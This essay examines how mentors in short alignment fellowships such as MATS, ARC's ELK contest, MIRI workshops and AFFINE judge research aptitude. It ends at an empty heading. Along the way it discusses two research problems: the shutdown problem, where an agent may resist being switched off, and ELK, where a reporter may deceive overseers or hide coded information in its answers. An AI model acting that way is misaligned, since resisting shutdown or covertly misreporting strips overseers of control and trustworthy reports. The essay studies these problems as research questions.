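# Judging aptitude for conceptual alignment research in short mentored programs

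## What mentors are asked to judge, and in how little time

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models, but conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument, definition and mathematics. A researcher states a worry about AI systems precisely enough to reason about it, then tries to establish something about it. Some newcomers enter through fellowships in which a mentor, an experienced researcher, supervises them for about three months. One such fellowship, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), runs in Berkeley and London and has a theory track whose methods it describes as "largely paper, pen, and proof". Mentors have to judge a newcomer's promise at this kind of work both before the fellowship starts and as it ends.

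### An example: the shutdown problem

An agent with almost any goal will usually do better at that goal if it keeps running, so a capable agent may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) made this worry a concrete research problem. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible) that would make the agent stop when someone presses the button. The function also had to give the agent no reason to prevent or cause the press, and make it pass this behavior on to any new system it builds. No proposal met all of these demands, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2014), described even this simple problem as "wide-open".

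An early idea, from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), was to make the agent indifferent to shutdown. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it carries on and 2 if someone shuts it down. Adding 8 units to the shutdown branch makes it expect 10 either way, so it gains nothing by stopping people from pressing the shutdown button. But it also gains nothing by repairing a broken button, and Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would repair it.

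In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem that accounts for much of the difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lays out its six assumptions. Five are fairly ordinary in decision theory, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C). The sixth is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed will reliably act to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. So an agent that leaves the button alone must lack a preference between the two.

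This suggests a solution that Thornley calls POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"), under which the agent may prefer one future to another only if both last equally long. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in toy grids, where they collect coins and can press a button that prolongs the game. The agents learned to choose among game lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within whichever length they got.

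Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he is not persuaded. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He argues that a request to stop is information, and that an agent that receives one should think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. His dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found, but drops it when told. He also objects that POST can make an agent give up large rewards. Even if pressing the button gives the trained agent three more steps and many more coins, it still picks the short game about as often as the long one, and there is no upper limit on the loss.

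Progress looks roughly like this. Over more than a decade, a vague worry became a definition, a proposed fix failed for a reason others could learn from, a theorem identified a preference that has to be removed, and a critic questioned whether the theorem applies to the cases people fear. *Corrigibility* left the general problem open, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described it as open nine years later.

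### Why the output is slow and hard to grade

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In much of the work on making models more capable, they check whether a number went up. In "normal science", they check whether a result fits the data or whether the math is right. In what he calls conceptual research, they mostly have to rely on "just thinking about it". He also counts philosophy and futurism as conceptual research, and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement in those fields much weaker.

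Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, because there are strong ways to check a proof, so his sense of "conceptual" is narrower than the definition above. The difference is useful to a mentor. Other mathematicians can confirm whether a fellow's proof is valid, but whether the theorem is about the right thing is a conceptual question even in Carlsmith's narrow sense, and Thorstad and Thornley differ on it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that conceptual progress matters a lot in normal science too. That seems right, and it makes the contrast one of degree.

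Mentors may also make systematic errors when they judge research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines "fuzzy tasks" as tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper is about AI agents doing alignment research, but the definition concerns human judgment, so it also applies to a mentor reading a fellow's draft. A second reader would help a good deal if mentors' errors were random, but helps less when the errors are systematic, because both readers can make the same one.

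No benchmark settles the matter, and researchers use different tests for whether someone has solved the shutdown problem, so the same work could pass one test and fail another. *Human Control* (2023) counts an agent as solving it if the human's expected utility does not fall below zero. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that people can safely turn the agent off, that it neither block nor force the shutdown, and that it otherwise pursue its objectives effectively. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage one.

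People also disagree about which problems are worth working on. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the catastrophic version of the shutdown problem to be hard, and a mentor who agrees with him will see less value in a neat lemma about shutdown buttons than a mentor who does not. MATS calls its theory track a "bet" that mathematical and philosophical foundations will matter once systems are much more capable, and warns that theory outputs typically have longer time horizons than empirical ones. One reason MATS gives for its separate Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months, is that foundational challenges often take years of concentrated effort.

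### From application to final report

MATS now runs three fellowships a year. The current theory track lasts ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026, and the next cohort will last twelve, from January to April 2027.

Applicants first fill in a general form that takes one or two hours and choose one or more tracks. Those who advance take standardized assessments and apply to streams. A stream is one mentor's (or mentor team's) group within the fellowship, with its own agenda and often its own admission test. The last stage may include interviews and a work test, a short graded task that resembles the real work. Mentors then rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and MATS combines the two rankings into a single offer for each person it admits. MATS says it selects about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned, machine-assisted analysis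 hosted outside MATS's site, reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, which is within that range.

At admission, the mentor has a form, some scores, and perhaps referees' answers, a test and a conversation, and must predict how a near-stranger will work for ten weeks on a problem that nobody has chosen yet. The qualities mentors look for are hard to observe. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes fit for Demski's stream on trust between agents as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Taken literally, with each skill scored out of 10, a candidate with 5 and 5 (product 25) is a better fit than one with 9 and 2 (product 18). Another theory mentor, in London, prefers people who can do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements", which is hard to test in an interview because an interview question is itself a problem statement.

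By default, Demski meets each fellow in his stream alone for an hour every week and holds a two-hour group meeting. He aims to settle the topic by the second week, while the London mentor expects fellows to be working almost entirely on a single problem by the third. A ten-week program therefore leaves seven or eight weeks for the chosen problem, with about ten hours of one-to-one conversation in total. Midway through, fellows traditionally submit a research plan, which in an earlier cohort had to include a threat model, a theory of change and a plan for the research. At the end they present their work at a symposium. Theory fellows also produce a paper, a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result. MATS expects many of them to keep refining it afterward, so the mentor is often reading unfinished work in the last week.

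At about that point, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which requires their mentor's endorsement. Reviewers also assess the program's milestones double-blind. In recent cohorts, MATS has accepted roughly 80 percent of extension applicants. The mentor has to judge whether an unfinished argument deserves another six months or more, usually before anyone can know whether it works.

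A reference is harder in one respect, because the next program or employer wants to know how the fellow will do on a different agenda under a different supervisor, and the mentor has seen only one project. A hiring decision is the largest commitment. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on explaining neural networks mathematically, hosts its MATS fellows in its own offices, and a mentor in that position may also have to say whether a fellow should be hired. According to MATS, 75 percent of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, so these questions must come up about most fellows.

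### The arithmetic of selection

Testing whether any of these judgments are good requires an outcome measure, meaning a later result to check them against, such as a mentor's rating at the end of the program or a publication.

Predictive validity is the correlation between a score at selection and a later outcome measure, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If five fellows scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an admission test and their mentors later rated them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 respectively, the correlation would be 0.8, far higher than one should expect from a real test. At a correlation of 0.3, if both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50 by chance.

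AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen non-success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random. Suppose two fellows succeeded, with scores of 9 and 6, and three did not, with scores of 7, 5 and 4. The success has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a success and a non-success, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when one can observe only people selected for high scores. In the earlier example of five fellows, those who scored 3, 4 and 5 on the test received ratings of 4, 3 and 5. If the program had admitted only those three, the correlation would have been 0.5, even with the same test. The effect is severe at the admission rates MATS reports. If a test correlates 0.5 with the outcome among all applicants and a program admits the top 5 percent of scorers, the correlation among fellows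 will be only about 0.21 (again assuming bell curves). Somebody looking only at fellows could easily conclude that a useful test was nearly worthless.

A false negative is a rejected applicant who would have done good work. If a program has 10 places and 200 applicants, 20 of whom would do good work, and it admits 5 of those 20 along with 5 others, it has 15 false negatives. Even a perfect test would leave 10, because there are only 10 places. The program can see that half of its fellows did well, but it can't see the 15 it missed unless it follows the people it turned away.

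### Four views on how to decide

Some people judge applicants by their answers to a selection problem, a hard question meant to show how a person thinks. Others trust only the work itself and want a trial period, in which the applicant does real work under observation for days to months before any longer commitment. One MATS stream made a trial part of admission for summer 2026. Ha (2025) announced that about 32 candidates would work online for five weeks and about eight of them would continue for twelve weeks in person.

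A third view is that the best evidence exists before the program starts, in the person's past work, referees' reports, and habits of thought such as research taste (judgment about which questions, assumptions and approaches are worth pursuing). MATS leans this way when it asks theory applicants for demonstrated ability at hard formal work, "ideally with written output we can read". The last view is that a few weeks are too short for anyone to judge aptitude, and that programs should postpone the verdict or treat it as very tentative.

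Much of the disagreement is about whether skill on clearly stated problems carries over to research where most of the work is finding the right statement, as it was with the shutdown button. People who set problems assume that it does. Those who favor a trial avoid that assumption, but they have to separate the fellow's contribution from that of a mentor who helped choose the topic and discussed it every week. Those who rely on past work may find that a newcomer has little of it, and what exists was also shaped by readers' comments and by luck.

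Every camp except the skeptics about short programs also needs a judge who can tell a good idea from fluency, which is ease and polish in writing or speech, whatever the quality of the ideas. It would help if two such judges usually agreed. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which describes Refine, its three-month incubator for conceptual researchers, also says that constant evaluation is corrosive for the people under it, so a mentor who is always judging may get worse work to judge. The camps also weigh mistakes differently. Someone who thinks the field badly needs a few unusual theorists will put up with many wasted places to avoid rejecting one of them, while someone with too few mentor hours will not.

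## The case for setting applicants hard problems

A selection problem lets a mentor judge an applicant's thinking directly, rather than rely on a degree or reference, which reflects someone else's judgment, often of work in a different field. If an applicant writes 500 words on how a particular plan for training an AI system would go wrong, the mentor can see how they reason about AI systems without knowing where they studied or whom they know. Anyone can try the problem, which matters a lot in conceptual alignment research because few newcomers have published anything relevant and some of the people who would be good at it work in unrelated jobs.

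The early MATS intakes relied heavily on setting applicants hard problems. According to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the organizers of what was then called SERI MATS asked each mentor for questions "sufficient to select candidates they would be happy to mentor", and applicants answered a separate set for each mentor they applied to. Successful applicants then did four weeks of part-time reading and a two-week research sprint to further test their fit before the main program began.

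John Wentworth was a mentor that summer and again in the winter of 2022–23, when Nate Soares of MIRI, Vivek Hebbar and Vanessa Kosoy were also mentors. The organizers warned applicants that some of the questions were quite hard, and that one strong application might be worth more than moderate ones to several streams. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* (2023) lists Wentworth and Hebbar as mentors again. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* (2023) still advised applicants to leave plenty of time, because many mentors set challenging questions.

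### What Hebbar and Soares asked

Hebbar and Soares set four problems for the winter 2022–23 intake, and *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* gives them in full. They called the problems "basically research questions" and expected good answers to have value as research. MIRI offered prizes, probably around $5,000, for excellent answers. Applicants were to concentrate on one or two problems and leave the rest blank.

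One problem asks the applicant to choose a published proposal for aligning an AI system and a specific task for it, such as protecting a diamond in a room from robbers and drones. The applicant describes the training process in as much detail as possible, then picks two or three arguments from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. For each argument, the applicant explains in about 250 words what it means for this proposal, whether it holds, what exactly would go wrong, and where the argument has loopholes. Then they suggest a repair. If the repair does not work, they say whether more brainstorming might find one that does, or whether some obstacle rules out every repair of that type.

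Another problem tests reading. The applicant reads 10 to 100 pages of someone's research agenda, then states its main idea in at most 100 words and, in another 100, what must be true of the world for the idea to work. Hebbar and Soares wanted this problem mostly for finding people who explain things well, though they thought it was also somewhat informative about researchers. A further problem has the applicant analyze any one point from Yudkowsky's case for pessimism or from the replies to it.

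### A weak answer and a strong one

The remaining problem is the best example because it is so short. In it, applicants describe a scheme for building an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe instead of serving human values, assuming an infinitely fast computer with unlimited memory. Hebbar and Soares said the question was largely a test of thinking concretely. They asked for detailed pseudocode where possible, because verbal descriptions "often hide the true difficulty of specifying a component", and for every difficulty the applicant noticed, including why abandoned ideas had failed.

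A weak answer might propose building a simulated world, putting an AI in it, and rewarding the AI whenever it makes diamond. Because the computer is infinitely fast, training could continue until the AI makes diamond as well as anything could. The last step would be to release the AI into the real world.

This answer leaves out two things, though it sounds complete. First, the reward has to come from some detector, and during training an AI that wants diamond gets the same reward as one that wants a high reading on the detector. The difference matters a great deal once the AI can tamper with the detector. Second, the answer gives no reason to expect the AI to behave in the real world as it did in the simulation. Hebbar and Soares later added a note asking anyone who used deep learning to specify the setup and explain why the result would generalize as claimed, so they had presumably seen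 or expected answers like this.

A stronger answer doesn't use a detector. The computer lists every program that would have produced the AI's sensor readings so far and treats each one as a hypothesis about the world. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. For every plan the AI could follow, the computer runs all the programs forward, counts the diamond in each predicted future, and takes the weighted average. The AI follows the plan with the highest average. Fooling a camera no longer helps, because the score depends on the diamond in the predicted world, not on what a camera shows.

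The applicant now looks for the step that will fail and finds it in "counts the diamond". Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others in a certain lattice. But the programs are arbitrary code. One might track atoms, while another might track only quantum fields, or something no physicist has thought of, and have nothing in its memory that corresponds neatly to carbon. Two programs can make the same predictions but represent the world in completely different ways, so a diamond counter written for one will return nonsense on the other.

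An obvious repair is to allow only programs that describe the world as atoms and bonds, since the applicant can write a counter for those by hand. But if the real world does not fit that format, the true hypothesis is missing from the list, and the AI acts on the least bad of many false ones. Few people would also notice at first that none of the hypotheses contains the machine the AI runs on, because no ordinary program can contain an infinitely fast computer. The AI therefore cannot represent the fact that breaking up this machine for its carbon would end its plans.

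Even the strong answer does not solve the problem, and a good applicant would say so. In the weak answer, ordinary words such as "reward" and "diamond" conceal the unsolved part. In the strong one, the applicant has replaced each of these words with an operation until they reach an operation they can't carry out, and can explain the drawbacks of the obvious fix. Nobody has the right answer, but a mentor can check for this without it.

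One applicant's published answer, which falls somewhere between these, is to simulate the physics of the universe for every possible AI design, calculate how much diamond results from each, and build the best one. This also avoids the detector. The applicant immediately asked where an accurate simulation would come from when physicists have no complete theory, and settled for the best current guess at the laws that govern large objects. The weak point seems to be that a search through every possible design will favor any design that exploits a mistake in the simulation. If the simulated laws are wrong about some rare kind of matter, the winning design may well depend on that error.

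### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a problem of this kind to everyone. The problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), also involves a diamond, which an AI system guards in a vault using controls too complicated for people to follow. People see only camera footage. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. To forecast well, it has to keep track of what is really happening, even if a thief has put a fake picture in front of the lens. ARC wants to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor knows.

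People can check the reporter's answers only in simple cases, where an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two differ when someone has tampered with the cameras in a way people can't detect, which is when people most need the truth. Entrants had to find a training method that would favor the honest reporter.

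Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant proposed a method, and ARC tried to describe a possible world in which the method would produce the imitator. ARC listed nine features that such a world might have. A proposal would win at least $5,000 if it coped with all of them, so that ARC had to think of something new to break it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that was either promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Entrants could send a rough outline for a quick opinion on whether it might qualify, and ARC encouraged them to ask questions "no matter how 'dumb' they are".

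The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 prize. ARC grouped the proposals by why they fail, so the results show fairly precisely what a proposal needed in order to do better.

Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers vary more. An honest reporter answers differently for an untouched vault and for a robbed vault with a faked picture, while an imitator gives the same answer for both because the footage is identical. But an imitator can also vary its answers by picking at random among stories that fit the footage. ARC had already listed this trick, so the best of these entries got $1,000.

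Others proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers are hard to use for that, but the reporter can hide useful information in its choice of words. ARC thought this loophole was nearly always available, and again gave only honorable mentions. Some entrants anticipated this and, for example, allowed only a few possible answers or required the answers to be consistent with each other. To break these proposals, ARC had to assume that the world contains enough details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, for the reporter to use its claims about them as a code. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, and the proposals won prizes.

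All of these ideas eventually failed, and the entrants who earned more had thought one step further ahead. Seeing how far ahead entrants thought is about as close as a written test can get to observing them do conceptual research.

ARC lists sixteen people or teams under the idea of a reporter that helps another AI, and only one under the quite different idea of penalizing sudden switches in a reporter's answers during training. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, but an imitator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC replied that the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the world it describes. ARC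 had underestimated how many entrants would converge on the same ideas. A mentor who uses a problem like this can learn who reaches the standard good idea, but will have to read more closely to find the rare person who has a different one.

### How ARC used the contest to find researchers

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires". ARC then had two researchers, and it worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The contest rules gave the broader purpose of helping people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, from the same period, says that ARC wanted one or two more people and was open to applicants with no research background. It most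 wanted to hear from anyone who was excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples. ARC did not hire on proposals alone, but also gave candidates interviews of one to two hours each and a paid, day-long work sample.

In a discussion of the contest, an ARC employee suggested, as a rough guide, that someone with a technical degree who was new to alignment would look like a pretty good fit if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, including ten hours of reading and ten of clearing up confusions. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment should need only two to eight hours. The employee added that taking longer or producing nothing was not evidence that a person would be a bad researcher. Mentors who set problems would benefit from more of this caution.

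Karnofsky is a good example of the aptitude an open problem can reveal. He had almost no formal technical education, but after 20 to 30 hours he had proposals that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged to be worth $15,000, although his seat on the board made him ineligible (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). He was hardly an outsider, though, because he had spent a great deal of time discussing AI with Paul Christiano, the head of ARC.

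ARC said that its grading involved "many fuzzy judgment calls", that it applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and that missing a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. It announced the awards before anyone could know whether the winners would go on to do good research. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, written for a later round, ARC said it had more need of people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, because its work on ELK had run into concrete problems in those fields. It still did not require experience in alignment, but the 2022 contest may have suited an earlier stage of the research better.

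### Do the answers show what the mentor wants to know?

Kosoy's selection questions, by contrast, are mathematical problems. Her stream, described in MATS's *Agent Foundations*, aims at a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. After applications for winter 2023–24 had closed, one applicant publicly asked how Kosoy had intended people to approach the questions and what knowledge or skill they were supposed to test. The applicant thought they could write tedious proofs for two of them without much general insight, but had no method for another. Nobody seems to have answered publicly.

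A tedious but correct proof is a fine answer if the mentor wants technical competence, and a poor one if the mentor wants insight. Kosoy looks for experience of proving difficult original theorems and of making vague ideas rigorous. A fully stated problem can test the first ability but not the second, because whoever wrote it has already made the idea rigorous. The diamond problem leaves that step to the applicant. Mentors who set "hard problems" may therefore be testing quite different abilities, depending on which kind they set.

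Some evidence also suggests that mentors gave written answers less weight than applicants assumed. One applicant to MATS's summer 2024 cohort recorded 31 hours of work on the process. They wrote answers for 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them. In all, they interviewed with twelve mentors and received five offers, including one from a mentor whose questions they had skipped for lack of time. They concluded that the questions might in effect have been optional, and that machine learning research experience close to the mentor's interests mattered far more than other experience, including their own conceptual work. This suggests that many mentors who set problems relied on something else, but it doesn't show that problems work badly. The account comes from one unusually successful applicant, and most of the cohort's 40 mentors did not do pure theory. Neel Nanda, another mentor,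 replied that his stream relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews.

### Speed, exposure and the setter's framing

Hard problems with deadlines favor people who think fast and people who have free evenings. One commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* had other commitments and said it would be easier to spread the work over a couple of weeks than to do it all at once. Longer deadlines help slower thinkers, but the work still takes just as many hours. If each of the 197 ELK proposals took 20 hours, entrants spent about 3,900 hours in total, or roughly two working years, and ARC paid about $70 an hour. Fellowships that set similar problems usually pay unsuccessful applicants nothing.

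Prior exposure is a more serious objection. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, a prize-winner estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea if he had not read an earlier comment by another entrant, and he suggested that ARC give that entrant a quarter of his prize money. In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS says that it teaches fellows the game of proposal and counterexample and the trick of first solving a problem with infinite computing power. Both techniques help applicants do well on ELK and the diamond problem. Someone who has spent a year on the right forums will already know them, so the test may partly measure what the fellowship would teach anyway.

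Mentors can address unequal exposure to hard problems by giving all applicants some practice material. As of early 2024, the University of Oxford's *Maths Admissions Test* page offered past papers with solutions back to 2010, and gave the average scores of all applicants and of those shortlisted for interview. A mentor could similarly share old problems with a weak answer and a strong one. Mentors could also use the ARC employee's sliding scale, which expects more from applicants with more exposure, but they would have to trust what applicants say about their past reading.

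Hard problems also favor applicants who accept the setter's framing. Hebbar and Soares start from a list of reasons for doom. ARC counts a proposal as broken if anyone can describe a possible world in which it fails, and it held proposals that relied only on better training data to a higher bar because it suspected that they could not work. An applicant who thinks the usual statement of a problem is mistaken, as Thorstad does about the shutdown problem, will find it hard to do well in such a test and may not enter at all. The setters did leave some room for dissent. Hebbar and Soares ask for the flaws in the arguments for doom, and ARC accepted arguments that some of its nine features were impossible or contradicted each other. A mentor with ten weeks may reasonably want a fellow who accepts the starting point, but this would be a bad way to choose everybody in a field that is unsure whether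 it has the right problems.

### When AI systems can do the problems

A mentor in 2026 can no longer assume, as one could in 2022, that the applicant wrote the answer, because AI systems now solve much of the mathematics that might suit take-home work. The diamond problem is probably no safer, because people have discussed its standard difficulties in public for years and a current model can presumably list them.

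The graders of one MATS admission test for summer 2026 had a separate label, "Cheated", for applicants flagged for misusing AI tools, according to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026), part of the same unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's site. Such a label works only if graders can recognize the misuse.

Supervised exams make it clear who did the work, but they bring back the objection about speed, since Karnofsky's 20 to 30 hours won't fit into an afternoon. Sending out the reading a few weeks ahead and withholding the question until the exam would partly fix this.

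An oral defense seems better suited to conceptual work. The applicant hands in a written answer, with or without help, and the mentor spends half an hour asking about it. The mentor might ask, for example, what the applicant's AI would do if the world turned out not to consist of atoms and bonds. An applicant who worked out the answer can usually carry on from there, while one who copied it will probably get stuck. One applicant to the 2024 cohort had interviews that mostly lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and some mentors spent them brainstorming research ideas, so the format is practical. Defenses for 100 applicants would take 50 hours of a mentor's time, about five times what a mentor spends alone with one fellow in a ten-week program, so only a shortlist can have them. Applicants can also rehearse with an AI system, and the format favors people who talk well.

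The remaining option is to allow AI and ask harder questions. Researchers use these systems every day, so a ban makes the test less like the job. A mentor could give the diamond problem to the strongest available model, hand its answer to every applicant, and ask for the worst flaw in it and whether anyone could repair it. The mentor would then be grading what the applicant adds. But how much an applicant can add changes with every new model, so the mentor has to redo the comparison for each intake, and applicants who can pay for better systems have an advantage. If the model's answer is already good, applicants may have very little to add, and the difference between two of them could come down to one sharp objection, which is not much to base an admission on.

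## The case for a trial period

A mentor who works with someone for a few weeks gets much more evidence of their aptitude than one sharp objection provides. Most of conceptual research happens between the first idea and the finished argument, and a written answer shows little of that work. In a trial, the mentor can see whether a newcomer takes an objection seriously, drops an idea that has stopped working, and finds the next question alone. A trial is also long enough to show what the newcomer does after four days without progress.

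Suppose two fellows start from Armstrong's idea of making an agent indifferent to shutdown. On Monday their mentor points out that this agent has no reason to repair a broken button. By Wednesday both have added a few units of utility for each repair, and the mentor objects that the agent can now gain utility by breaking the button and repairing it. On Friday one fellow returns with a penalty for breaking the button. The mentor says that the agent could leave the button where somebody else will break it, and the fellow adds a penalty for carelessness. The other fellow has stopped adding patches and asks whether any reward could avoid the problem, since rewarding the agent for anything to do with the button gives it a reason to bring that thing about. That question is close to the theorem that Thornley eventually proved. A test that ended on Wednesday would have given both fellows the same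 mark.

Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach people alignment research, says his main difficulty was getting them to seriously try the hard problems. They moved to something easier or went off to study mathematics, because studying linear algebra may be hard "but at least the path is clear". He made this point in a comment on *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, AFFINE's funding proposal for a month-long seminar. He thinks researchers need to be able to handle situations with no obvious next step. A selection problem can hardly test this, because working on the problem is the obvious next step. Over a few weeks, a mentor can notice that a fellow has read three more chapters and not gone back to the question. Sometimes the fellow needs those chapters, though, so the mentor still has to judge.

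### MIRI's workshops and fellows program

In the mid-2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hired researchers in stages. A candidate usually began by working on one of MIRI's published problems, perhaps in a MIRIx group, an independent study group whose expenses MIRI paid. The candidate then attended a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, also at MIRI's expense, where they and the researchers could get to know each other. If that went well, the candidate did contract research for part of the week, and a full-time job could follow. Either side could stop before each new, larger commitment.

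Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, reports that six summer workshops and a three-week Summer Fellows Program led directly to two job offers, one of them to Scott Garrabrant. At the first workshop that year, Garrabrant had proposed a conjecture connecting the length of proofs with what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Sam Eisenstat disproved both the conjecture and a revised version. Garrabrant also worked for MIRI as a research associate, a paid role for people based elsewhere, and joined full time in December. He later developed logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI considered it serious progress on at least two of its main open problems.

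This is the best example of a trial working for conceptual research. Someone grading the conjecture as a test answer would have had to mark it wrong twice, but people in the room could see how he arrived at it and what he did when it failed. However, it is a single success picked out afterward, and a list of offers doesn't include the people MIRI overlooked at the same events.

By 2019 the fellows program lasted only two weeks, according to its announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*. Organizers interviewed the finalists before admitting them. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the program jointly with MIRI, spent part of the time training participants in careful reasoning, and another part covered MIRI's view of AI risk. That left "multiple days" for participants and MIRI staff to work together on open questions. One of the program's four aims was what the organizers called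 generative research skill, which includes being able to "locate a good question". Mentors want to see this ability, but a few days gives them little time to observe it.

The two organizations also ran shorter workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which MIRI used partly for recruiting. On its page *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI says it was not actively planning more workshops as of 2023. It still uses trials, though, and in *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) describe an eight-week fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Fellows choose or design a project in the first week and spend the other seven on it. One of the fellowship's main goals was to find full-time staff, though for governance work rather than conceptual alignment.

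### AFFINE's month without a required result

The AFFINE seminar ran from April 28 to May 28, 2026, in a chateau near Prague, with thirty participants. The organizers wanted newcomers to gain a deep understanding of the alignment problem and did not expect new research. Participants picked a topic, read and talked about it until they understood it, and then taught it to others, using an app where people could offer to explain things. Each week had talks and workshops on four days and sessions led by participants on two.

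The seminar was also meant as a trial. In the call for applications, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, the organizers said that if they had enough money, about ten of the most promising participants would continue for a full year. They would choose them partly for how well they had worked with others.

The most useful lesson for mentors is that participants may try to please them even after being told they won't be judged on output. *AFFINE a retrospective* reports that participants did not believe this assurance, and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and provide it. A participant recalls that halfway through, the organizers held a mandatory session to tell everyone to stop focusing so much on presentable output. According to the organizers, it finally worked to tell participants outright that they were there for ambitious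 theory, not for anything on which they could make much headway in a month. After that, people filled whiteboards instead of writing papers.

The participants had some reason for their disbelief, since the organizers had announced in advance that they would choose ten people to continue. If it takes half of a month-long trial to get people to behave naturally, a mentor has only two weeks of good evidence. The organizers want their next seminar to have fewer scheduled activities, a contact mentor for each participant, and an early introduction to the hardest problems.

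Nobody yet knows whether the month would have picked the right ten people. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but that measures satisfaction, and the organizers say the numbers don't matter. In a funding request after the event, AFFINE still described a longer fellowship as something it would like to start.

### Nanda's stages, and why theory is different

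Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its output. This is empirical research, but his MATS stream has the most carefully staged trial of any considered here. Applicants choose a problem in the field, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most), and send in a write-up. They may use any AI tools, because Nanda wants to know how well they would do with the tools they would really use. He asks for this much work to find promising people who don't look good on paper, but he still calls the result "super noisy".

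Next comes a paid five-week online trial, called the exploration phase, for about 32 people. In the summer 2026 round it runs from February 2 to March 6, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mailing list for mathematicians. For three weeks participants work part-time, reading and doing small projects of several days each with other participants. They then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and their performance in it largely decides who continues in person. In one earlier cohort, five of the eight who continued had very little previous experience in the field.

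Nanda says that all his recent fellows have published a paper at a leading machine learning conference. They had passed two rounds of selection and worked under his supervision, so it's unclear from their record how much either round contributed. But the record suggests that five weeks are enough to find people who can do this kind of work.

A short trial allows fewer rounds of feedback in conceptual research than in empirical research. Two people studying a neural network can form a hypothesis in the morning and find out by evening that it is wrong, so a two-week sprint may contain ten or more such rounds. In conceptual work, the nearest equivalent to a failed experiment is usually someone else's objection, so a fellow who meets the mentor for an hour every week gets only two rounds in two weeks. The mentor could meet each fellow every day, but with several fellows on trial this would take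 up most of the working week.

### Open Philanthropy's three-month trials

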